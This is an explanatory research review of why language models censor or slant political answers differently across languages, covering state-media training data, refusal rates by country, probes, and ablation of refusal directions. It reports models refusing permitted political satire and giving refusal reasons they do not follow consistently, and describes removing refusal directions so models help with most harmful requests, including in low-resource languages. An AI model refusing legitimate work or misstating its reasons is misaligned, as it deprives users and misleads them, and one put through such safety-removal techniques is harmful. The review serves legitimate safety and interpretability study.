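The last row differs from the others, which suggests that developers can avoid this pattern. Across all ten models, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (2.8 to 27) because there were only ten countries.

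Local law can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for material critical of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% for Taiwan and 47.5% for the others. The models may associate Taiwan with the sensitivity of Chinese politics. The Board's Taiwan figures for Gemini and DeepSeek conflict with the overall rates in its text, apparently because the two families' labels were swapped.

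Some refusals mentioned the law. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce content that broke Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which ban insults to the monarchy. Other refusals stated rules that the models did not follow consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but made one against Donald Trump and one against King Charles in all five attempts. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

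The Oversight Board argues that the models extend repressive speech limits to people in free countries, because its queries came from an Australian internet address. Its flyer prompt is weak evidence for this. The prompt began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there and might be in danger. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane protesting against events in China, but none of its prompts described such a case. The limerick prompt is a better test because it did not mention a protest, and models refused it less often than the flyer prompt.

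Answers to the opinion prompts also suggest a concern for users' safety. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest if the government was restrictive. They mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for permissive governments. The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause. Even if developers only want to protect users, the result is politically uneven, because several of these models will more readily help someone criticise an elected president than an absolute monarch.

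## How the language of the training data shapes political answers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, although neither company has an obvious reason to want that. One explanation is the text that the models learn from in pretraining.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make the token that actually comes next in a text more likely, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose Chinese documents usually complete the phrase "China's political system is" with praise for people's democracy, while English documents usually complete it with "authoritarian". The model can learn both completions because the preceding tokens differ between the two languages. Post-training then starts from a model that has learned a different completion in each language.

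A government can influence these habits by adding or removing text. Suppose that 60 of 100 documents favour the government and 40 criticise it. If censors delete 30 of the critical ones, the favourable share rises from 60% to 86%. Propagandists would have to publish 180 more favourable documents to reach the same share.

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (Nature, July 2026), reports six studies that looked for this influence. For China, the studies mostly examined text that the state adds, which is easier to trace than text that no longer exists.

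### Official wording in the training data

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that appear to follow scripts from the Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers searched for the same wording in almost 190 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs and saw signs of copying in 86% and 95% of those just above the threshold.

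More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched official wording. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Official wording is therefore most common in the text from which a model learns about Chinese politics.

Only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news websites. The ten domains with the most matches include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. A developer who excluded Xinhua and the People's Daily would therefore leave most of this text in the training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media by web domain in another open dataset, FineWeb-2, and found that those domains supplied only 0.2% of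 its Chinese pages. The two results are compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, although the datasets and lists of websites differ.

Waight and colleagues also report that matches with state articles were about 12 times as common as matches with Chinese-language Wikipedia when they searched for both by wording. Their higher figure of 41 is a less fair comparison because it counts Wikipedia pages by web address. Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state article, so the 1.64% measures the spread of official language, not the number of reprinted articles. It probably understates the share of all text that is state-influenced, because the match rate was higher when the researchers used Xinhua articles and state television transcripts instead.

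Some languages are far more exposed to state media than Chinese. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2. A few outlets can therefore have a large influence in a language with little text online. The figures include every country's state media, including some editorially independent outlets, so the Uyghur text doesn't necessarily favour Beijing.

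### Reciting official phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of the companies' models had memorised state text. They selected about 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and the same number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters had to be changed to turn the model's ending into the real one.

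The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as of the ordinary ones. The state phrases don't appear to be easier to guess, because their openings had more varied endings in CulturaX. Only 6% of these openings had a single recorded ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones.

This is good evidence that state wording was in the training data. It can't show whether that wording made the models' political answers more favourable to China, because a model can reproduce a slogan and still describe China critically.

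### Adding state news to a small model

The ideal test would train a large model twice, once with the state text and once without it. That would cost far too much, so Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news from official and commercial newspapers;
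- other news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
- general web text from CulturaX of similar length, without any documents that closely resembled state-coordinated media.

Each version received up to 64,000 training examples, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy and the original model the same post-training on 6,706 general instructions, nearly all in English, and then asked each one 144 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. For each question, GPT-4o judged which answer was more favourable to China, the altered model's or the original's.

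After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the altered model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the additional text made no difference. The other two sets of documents also raised the score, but by less. The difference was large for the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese.

| Additional Chinese text | Answer after 64,000 examples |
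|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a socialist democracy |

The version trained on general Chinese web text also became more favourable, and answered that local elections were "fair and just". Part of the shift therefore doesn't depend on scripted news, though general Chinese web text isn't neutral either, since much of it has passed through censorship. The stricter comparison, with other state-controlled news, suggests that scripts have an effect beyond that of the press in which they appear. However, the topics matched only in broad categories such as local politics, so differences in subject matter could explain some of that additional effect.

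The experiment shows that state text can cause slant, but not how much slant the same text causes in a commercial model when it is mixed into trillions of tokens. The researchers added the state news at the end of pretraining, and text used late in training tends to affect a model more than text used earlier. They advise caution for this reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their article for the political science site Good Authority. They also changed only a small set of added weights instead of retraining the whole model.

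The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is not specific to one model. When they repeated the original experiment with the same post-training instructions translated into Chinese, the altered models were closer to the original model in favourability. Post-training in Chinese may therefore weaken some habits in a model's Chinese answers that post-training in English leaves untouched.

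### Shared tokens and spillover

The additional news was all in Simplified Chinese, but it also changed answers in other languages. Apart from Simplified Chinese, the effect was strongest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean. It was weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, and English answers shifted somewhat too.

Waight and colleagues attribute this order to shared tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which training adjusts. The word for democracy, 民主, has the same two characters in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and Japanese. If training on Chinese news changes how the model represents those characters, it also changes how the model processes a Japanese question that contains them. Korean shares fewer tokens with Simplified Chinese because it mostly uses its own alphabet.

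The order of the languages fits this account, but the languages also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the number of shared tokens. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which researchers trained bilingual models on six language pairs and controlled how much vocabulary each pair shared. Models with any shared vocabulary transferred what they had learned between languages better than models with none, and more overlap generally helped. Tokens with the same meaning in both languages contributed most. The tests covered reading and reasoning, so they support the proposed mechanism but do not show that political slant spreads the same way.

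Shared tokens could also help explain why Ozerov found only a slight difference between Simplified and Traditional Chinese on open questions. A user in Taipei who writes in Traditional characters may still get answers influenced by mainland text. However, shared tokens can't be the only way this influence spreads, because English shares very few tokens with Chinese and the answers in English still shifted a little.

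### The same pattern in commercial models

If commercial models have learned from state text in the same way, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered study in November 2023. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, both shown in the same language, without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. They chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

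That second average combines questions about other countries on which most of the assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer with others on which most preferred the English-prompted one. In a larger audit with model judges, all four models favoured China more in Chinese, from 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several also favoured Russia and North Korea more, but they showed no clear preference for or against Britain or the United States. These differences between countries might explain some of the variation between questions. They might come from Chinese media that treat governments friendly to China kindly, whereas warmth towards every country would not produce them.

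The researchers replaced their own questions with 952 from real users, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and again found more favourable answers in Chinese. Most of these questions came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 98 WildChat prompts about Chinese politics, almost half asked the model to write something, often a school essay or a text for work. Slant can therefore end up in a user's own writing, where readers have no reason to suspect that it came from a model.

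These audits found the difference that the training-data explanation predicts, but the models' guesses about the user's location or different post-training examples in each language could also produce it.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

State text should matter elsewhere too, particularly where one government dominates what people publish in a language. Waight and colleagues therefore chose 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The sample includes Vietnam and Hungary but leaves out countries that speak languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which no single government controls most of the media. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about each country's politics in English and in the country's own language, using about 134 prompts per country.

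The less free a country's press was, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. For the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so. Results were similar with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models.

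This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. They may have less text online, for example, or a more deferential style of writing about authority. The researchers partly addressed this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The relationship with press freedom largely disappeared, so it's unlikely that some languages simply produce warmer answers about any country. This doesn't rule out that people in some of these countries really do write more favourably about their own governments.

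*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives some evidence for that possibility. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. They leaned towards Ukraine in every language, by 70 points out of a possible 100 in Ukrainian, 54 in Swedish, 45 in Russian and 43 in Mandarin. This lean was weaker in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries).

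State media may have shaped those public attitudes, but the models could also have learned them from ordinary people's writing. If Russian state control were the only cause, support for Ukraine should be weakest in Russian, but it was weaker in Mandarin and weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Poor data may partly explain the Sango result, since a model that handles a language poorly might give more middling ratings. Chupilkin suggests information warfare as a possible cause but does not trace any narrative to training data.

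A test on a less political topic supports the idea that official text matters more when most of a language's speakers live in one country. Waight and colleagues asked models in 56 languages when children should receive particular vaccines. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national recommendation about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and about 17% of the time when 98% did. However, all three models they tested usually gave the American schedule, whatever the language.

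### Old models and unknown data

The researchers ran the audits in the Nature paper between late 2023 and early 2025, on models that have mostly since been retired. In Good Authority, they write that the paper spent almost a year and a half in review and that they reran their analyses of commercial models on newer ones before publication. The relationship with press freedom still holds, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, and so does the gap between Chinese and English in *Model Audit*.

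The age of the models is therefore a weak objection to the general finding. The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones, though, because the researchers used different judges and left out refused questions. Leaving these out removed 33.6% of the cross-national questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, reports that newer models complete more state phrases than older ones, but only the newer models received a system prompt telling them to continue the text without comment, which may account for part of the increase.

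The objection that the researchers lacked access to commercial training data is harder to answer. Osmonbekov asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for comment, but none responded. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, the researchers reply that no single test can reveal how a commercial model learned its answers, so they combined several. The memorisation test suggests that commercial models were trained on state text, the Llama experiment shows that such text can cause slant, and the audits find slant where the theory predicts it.

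Together, these results make it likely that training data contribute to the gap between languages. They don't show how much training data contribute compared with post-training or guesses about the user. To measure this, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the state text, which only a few companies can afford at full scale.

Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that AI companies tried to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind when they controlled the media. But the researchers expect governments to try to influence chatbots this way in future, now that the incentive is clear.

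### A different starting point in each language

These results mean that pretraining data tend to increase conformity with Beijing's line in Chinese answers and reduce it in English ones. The evidence for the effect in English is less direct, but one hint is that the original Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, described China as autocratic in its answers even when the question was in Chinese.

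Suppose that, before post-training, a model gives the official account in 60% of its Chinese answers and 10% of its English ones. One developer wants the official account in 90% of answers in both languages, and another wants it in at most 5%. The table shows how much post-training would have to change the odds that the model gives the official account.

| Target in both languages | Change needed in Chinese | Change needed in English |
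|---|---|---|
| 90% official answers | Multiply the odds by 6 | Multiply the odds by 81 |
| 5% official answers | Divide the odds by about 28 | Divide the odds by about 2 |

The first developer needs to do most of its work in English, and the second in Chinese. The same amount of post-training in each language would leave a wide gap. For example, if the first developer increased the odds sixfold in both languages, its model would reach 90% in Chinese but only 40% in English.

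Cleaning the training data could reduce the slant at its source, but it is difficult. A filter would have to recognise official wording, because most of the copies are on ordinary websites. It would also remove up to a quarter of the Chinese documents about some leaders and institutions, and it could not restore the criticism that censors have deleted. Waight and colleagues note that companies could instead hide the gap between languages through extensive fine-tuning or by translating questions internally. A model that translated every Chinese question into English would be more consistent, but its answers would then depend on the English training data.

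Even the English data are changing. Li and colleagues found that the share of English state-media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent jump came mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages for training. State media still made up only about 0.2% of all English pages, so the immediate effect is probably small. But a model trained on next year's web may not have the same starting point in English as a model measured today.

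## What happens inside a model when the language changes

Training text can lead a model to respond differently in Chinese and English, but that doesn't explain how the model handles a particular question. GLM-Z1 answered every English question about Tiananmen that Frank asked, but refused to discuss the subject in Chinese. The model may not process the English questions as politically sensitive, or it may recognise the subject in both languages but have learned to respond differently. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares English and Swahili, describes two similar possibilities, in which a model has either separate concepts for each language or a shared concept that it expresses differently in each.

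If a model fails to recognise a subject in one language, the developer has to train it to recognise the subject there, but if it already does so in every language, the developer has to change how it responds.

### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses as input. In Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers who run a model themselves can record these numbers and look for information that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

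One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe can separate sensitive questions from ordinary ones, the hidden states contain information that distinguishes them, but the model may not use that information when it writes an answer.

Researchers can also subtract the average hidden state for ordinary questions from the average for sensitive ones. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for sensitive questions and (1, 2) for ordinary ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. Researchers call such a difference a direction, and they compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

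To test whether a direction causes a behaviour, researchers strengthen or remove it while the model is running. If the answers change, and changing an unrelated direction has little effect, the first direction helps to produce the behaviour.

### Why perfect probe accuracy proves little

In the March 2026 study that included GLM-Z1, Frank trained probes on nine open-weight models from five developers. The 48 prompts were 24 questions on six subjects sensitive to the Party, each matched with a question on another subject. The probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer tested in every model.

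This is weak evidence that the models recognise political sensitivity, because probes also scored 100% at telling questions about food from questions about technology. Frank then shuffled the political labels at random, which made them meaningless, and probes on Qwen3-8B still reached 100% from the third layer onwards.

Frank's probes could fit any labelling of the 48 prompts, because each hidden state contains thousands of numbers. In general, a linear classifier that uses *d* numbers per point can fit any labelling of *d* + 1 points, barring special arrangements. For example, a straight line can separate three points on a page into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line.

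A better test is to try a probe on a subject that was not in its training data. Frank trained probes on five of the six subjects, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until each subject had been left out once. Probes trained on shuffled labels, which have no pattern to carry over, scored about 50% in a similar test on unseen prompts, the same as guessing. With the real labels, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across the eight models for which Frank reports this test. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 99%, so Chinese models are not the only ones that recognise these subjects.

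These figures come from each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. Across a band of layers fixed in advance, accuracy was 78.8% for GLM-4, an older Zhipu model, and 83.3% for Phi-4, though it changed little for most of the other models. The test sets were tiny, and Frank's count of prompts per subject adds up to only half of the stated 48. The matched questions were about subjects unconnected with the Party, so a probe might succeed by detecting Chinese politics in general rather than what makes a question sensitive.

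### Recognising a subject and choosing a response

Frank proposes that a model detects a subject, selects a policy for handling it (a step Frank calls "routing"), and then produces output that follows the policy. On this account, detection is easy because almost any two subjects can be distinguished using the model's hidden states, while the policy is learned in post-training. Two models could therefore detect the same subject and respond in opposite ways. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, seems to detect political questions without having learned to censor them. It refused none in English and only about 6% in Chinese.

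To test whether the detected signal affects answers, Frank removed the political direction from four models. Frank reports that refusals disappeared, while removing a sentiment, formality or random direction changed little. Three of the models still gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. However, 39% of Qwen3-8B's answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. In that model, the direction apparently carries knowledge of the subject as well as the tendency to refuse.

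The evidence from the other three models is weaker than Frank's summary suggests, because they censored little to begin with. In the sample that people checked, accurate answers rose only from 15 of 32 to 17, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. Even in Qwen3-8B, the result depended on how Frank defined the direction. A direction based on Tiananmen questions removed nearly all refusals on that subject, but one based on eight subjects reduced refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

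### Four styles of answer in Chinese

The models differed much more in their Chinese answers than in how well the probes worked on them. Two people coded 128 answers from four models, using categories that can overlap.

| Model | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
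| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Qwen mostly gave the official account, DeepSeek combined it with evasion and invented facts, GLM-4 was usually accurate, and Phi-4 tended to deflect. The coders agreed completely on refusals, well on official framing, moderately on wrong facts, and least on evasion. Each model's 32 answers seem to come from 16 prompts, each answered once normally and once after Frank removed an unrelated direction, so they contain less information than answers to 32 different prompts would.

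The next table compares refusals in the two languages. A model judge scored the slant of the Chinese answers, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (entirely the Party's account).

| Model | Average slant in Chinese | Chinese prompts refused (of 16) | English prompts refused (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-4 | 1.08 | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.83 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 3.54 | 2 | 0 |
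| Qwen3-8B | 4.83 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |

GLM-Z1's three refusals amount to 18.8% of the Chinese prompts. Only half of the English prompts were as harshly worded as the Chinese ones, so the fair comparison is three refusals out of 16 in Chinese against none out of 16 in English. If three refusals fell at random among those 32 prompts, all three would be in Chinese about 11% of the time. The first four models in the table refused Chinese prompts 11 times in total and never refused an English one, which is harder to attribute to chance, although all four received the same prompts.

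Qwen3-8B refused 12.5% of prompts in English and 25% in Chinese, but the difference may not be due to language. If all four of the English prompts it refused were harshly worded, its refusal rate on comparable prompts was 25% in both languages.

Phi-4's refusals rose by the same amount as GLM-Z1's, so a gap between languages isn't by itself evidence of a policy of following Beijing. Frank attributes Phi-4's refusals to ordinary caution because it refused only harshly worded prompts. But all the Chinese prompts were harshly worded, so we can't tell from this test whether GLM-Z1 would also refuse a neutral question in Chinese.

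Those two models do differ in their slant scores. So do GLM-Z1 and GLM-4, which come from the same developer and, according to Frank, have the same architecture but different post-training. GLM-Z1 and GLM-4 refused equally often in Chinese, but GLM-Z1's answers were far more slanted. This suggests that post-training can change how models respond to a subject they both recognise.

### From refusal to slant in the Qwen models

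The table covers three generations of Qwen models, and the main change across them was in refusals, which were rare in Qwen2.5, became more common in Qwen3 and then disappeared. Frank interprets the results as a shift from refusing to answering in approved terms, but Qwen2.5, the oldest model, already slanted its answers heavily. Yang and colleagues' tests with images show a much clearer rise in slant than the table does.

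The maximum scores should also be treated with some caution. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's 16 answers were short scripts that the judge also described as resembling refusals. In a separate check of 96 answers, the same judge model labelled 43 as evasive, but a human agreed with only 14 of those labels. The judge often mislabelled incomplete answers as political evasion.

As a control, Frank asked about comparable Western events, such as the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970. All the models scored about 1 on these questions. But Frank did not score Chinese versions of these questions, so the control answers differ from the Chinese answers about China in both language and country.

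### Whether the models recognise the subject in Chinese

Frank concludes that the language of a prompt changes a model's output but not its detection of the subject. This is an inference, because the study did not measure detection in Chinese. It ran its probes on a separate set of 48 prompts and used the 16 Chinese prompts only to test behaviour.

A failure to recognise sensitive subjects in either language is a poor explanation for why GLM-Z1 refused some questions in Chinese but none in English. In Chinese, it refused questions on only three subjects and answered others that were worded just as harshly, so something in the model must distinguish those subjects. In English, a probe identified sensitive subjects perfectly in the held-out test, yet the model answered every question.

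Slant is harder to interpret, because a model may give the official account just by continuing in the terms of its Chinese training text, as Llama 2 did after Waight and colleagues added state news to its training data. High slant in Chinese therefore doesn't show that a model has recognised a sensitive subject and selected a policy for it.

The missing test is to train a probe on English political questions and apply it to Chinese translations of questions on subjects left out of its training. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, using a probe for whether an AI agent has encountered malicious instructions hidden in its material. The probe, trained in English, scored a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese, where guessing would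 give 0.5. A probe for this concept therefore transfers between the two languages in one of Frank's models, but one for political sensitivity might not transfer as well.

### Where the model chooses its policy

In *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026), Frank looks for the components that turn detection of a sensitive subject into refusal. He focuses on attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. The signal for a sensitive subject forms around layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, then helps start the refusal, and heads in later layers strengthen it.

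To find the gate, Frank swapped the activity of individual heads between a sensitive prompt and a matched ordinary one. Swapping the gate's activity closed only 1.1% of the measured gap between the two prompts, but in a test against chance, none of 10,000 tries produced an equally strong combined result. Switching the gate off also weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank checked. However, Frank tried these swaps on only ten heads, so another head might matter more.

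Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B had a similar sequence at different locations, but changing a single head hardly affected their answers. In a sample that people checked, Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests, and still refused 32 when Frank disabled its gate. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced the number of refusals to eight. In Gemma, intervening on a group of heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place. Refusal therefore seems to depend on many components, at least in Phi-4-mini.

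This provides some evidence from inside the model for the middle step of Frank's sequence, but only for refusals. Frank did not compare Chinese with English prompts, so the study doesn't show where the language of a question changes the policy. The study also had few political refusals to analyze, because Qwen3-8B refused only nine of 120 political prompts, and Tiananmen was the only subject it refused consistently.

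Separate evidence indicates that slant also has an internal component. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a method that searches for internal features present in one model and absent from another, without specifying those features in advance. A comparison of Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 found a feature in Qwen that the researchers labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Turning the feature up or down changed both censorship and agreement with the Party's account. In Llama, the method found a feature for American exceptionalism. The published examples for Qwen use English prompts, so they don't show whether a question in Chinese activates the feature more strongly.

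### One refusal direction in many languages

Studies of general safety have compared languages more directly. They use requests for help with crimes and other harm, which most developers want a model to refuse in every language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated such requests and harmless ones into 13 languages besides English. They computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in English, then removed it while models answered in the other languages. Refusals fell sharply in all 13 languages.

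Removing a direction taken from Chinese, German or Thai likewise made three models help with about 90% or more of the harmful requests in almost every language. The directions were also nearly parallel across languages. A model that refuses harmful requests in English and Chinese therefore seems to use much the same internal signal for both.

However, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests were less distinct from each other outside English. The table shows how often models helped with harmful requests, and a separation score that is higher when the two groups form tighter clusters that are farther apart.

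| Model | Helped in English | Helped in Chinese | Separation in English | Separation in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 11.9% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker separation lets harmful requests through, but this can't be the whole explanation. In Llama, requests in Yoruba were better separated than those in Chinese (0.32 against 0.23), yet the model helped with 83% of the harmful Yoruba requests.

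*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) offers another explanation. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in languages with plenty of online text, including Chinese, and 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. A direction in the models' activations, learned from the first group of languages, usually still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, but the scores along it had shifted downwards.

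Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 10. In English, harmful requests score about 15 and harmless ones about 5. In Swahili, they score about 9 and 2. A probe with a threshold of 6 would separate the harmful Swahili requests from the harmless ones, but the model would refuse neither. Recalibrating the threshold would fix this model. Aziz and colleagues improved refusals in most cases with a method that used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, but in Qwen, most of the remaining failures were requests that their classifier had correctly labelled as harmful.

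### When directions do not carry over

The training behind a direction limits how useful it is. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model helped with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English.

When Ivanova removed the Belarusian direction, the model helped with 93% of the harmful English requests. Removing the Bashkir direction left the English figure at 6%, almost unchanged. Removing the Tajik direction raised the English figure to 33% but did not change the figure for Tajik.

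The raw figures can mislead because the rate for a model that already helps with 92% of requests can rise by at most eight points. Ivanova therefore divides the increase by the largest increase possible. Removing the English direction raised the Bashkir rate from about 88% to 98%, roughly four fifths of the possible increase. Transfer went only one way between these two languages, since the Bashkir direction didn't work on English. These results come from a single model, and Ivanova checked the translations without being a native speaker of the three languages.

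Similarly, Frank's March study found that the political direction was stable in Qwen models that censor, but varied much more with the choice of prompts in Phi-4 and GLM-4, which mostly don't censor. If directions become well defined only where training has taught a model to act on them, the political direction in GLM-Z1 might be clearer in Chinese than in English, but nobody seems to have tested this.

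### Shared recognition and separate output

If the signal is shared across languages, the differences between languages may arise later in the model. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised parts, called experts. In the middle layers, the directions for harmful requests in English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. In those layers, the sets of experts most closely linked to harm in English and in the Indian languages overlapped by 0.43, where 1 means identical sets. By the last layer, the overlap had fallen to 0.03, no higher than chance.

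The model thus seems to detect harm in a way that is shared across languages, but to put the result into words through parts that differ by language. Kompella and Mahajan offer this as a possible explanation for uneven refusals. They found the same rise and fall in overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Work on other tasks is consistent with this explanation. *Test, then Route* (2026) found that, across six languages, models use their middle layers to check whether a condition holds. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) cites research that traces inconsistent factual answers across languages to late layers.

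Not every model necessarily works this way. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that the shared refusal signal breaks down in models whose representations of safety and language are closely entangled. The English–Swahili comparison also favours separate pathways, partly because English descriptive terms hardly appeared inside a model processing Swahili. That evidence is preliminary, and a model could share a concept across languages without representing it in English words.

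### How far the safety results apply to politics

Models may use different signals for politics and general safety. In four of the five models that Frank compared, the political direction was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful requests. The result for GLM-4 was less clear, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.93 for one set of political prompts but only 0.16 at the same layer for a broader set. Separate signals could still trigger the same refusal mechanism. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also reduced political censorship, though about a third of the answers were still refusals.

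Models refuse harmful requests less often in Chinese than in English, but in Frank's tests and in Pan and Xu's, they mostly refused political questions more often in Chinese. If models are worse at recognizing what to refuse in Chinese, that could explain the gap on harmful requests, but it would also predict fewer refusals of political questions.

A shifted score might explain both, because a model with a single threshold for all languages would refuse more political questions in Chinese if they scored higher there than in English, even without a separate policy for Chinese. Frank's results are consistent with either this explanation or a policy that depends on the language. Measuring the political scores of parallel prompts in both languages would help tell them apart. If the scores were equal and the answers still differed, the difference would have to come from how the model acts on the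 score, and training that relies on shared internal pathways might not remove it.

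## Whether fine-tuning in one language carries over to others

Post-training on English examples changes weights that a model also uses when it answers in Chinese or Swahili. If the new behaviour carries over fully, a developer needs to write examples in only one language. If it carries over only partly, training can leave existing differences between the model's answers in different languages or create new ones. Most experiments on this question train models to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal is easy to recognise in any language.

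### Why a change may carry over only in part

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the examples. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights slightly the opposite way. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, analyse how such a step affects other languages. To a first approximation, a training step on English examples also reduces the loss on Chinese examples to the extent that the gradients for the two languages point the same way.

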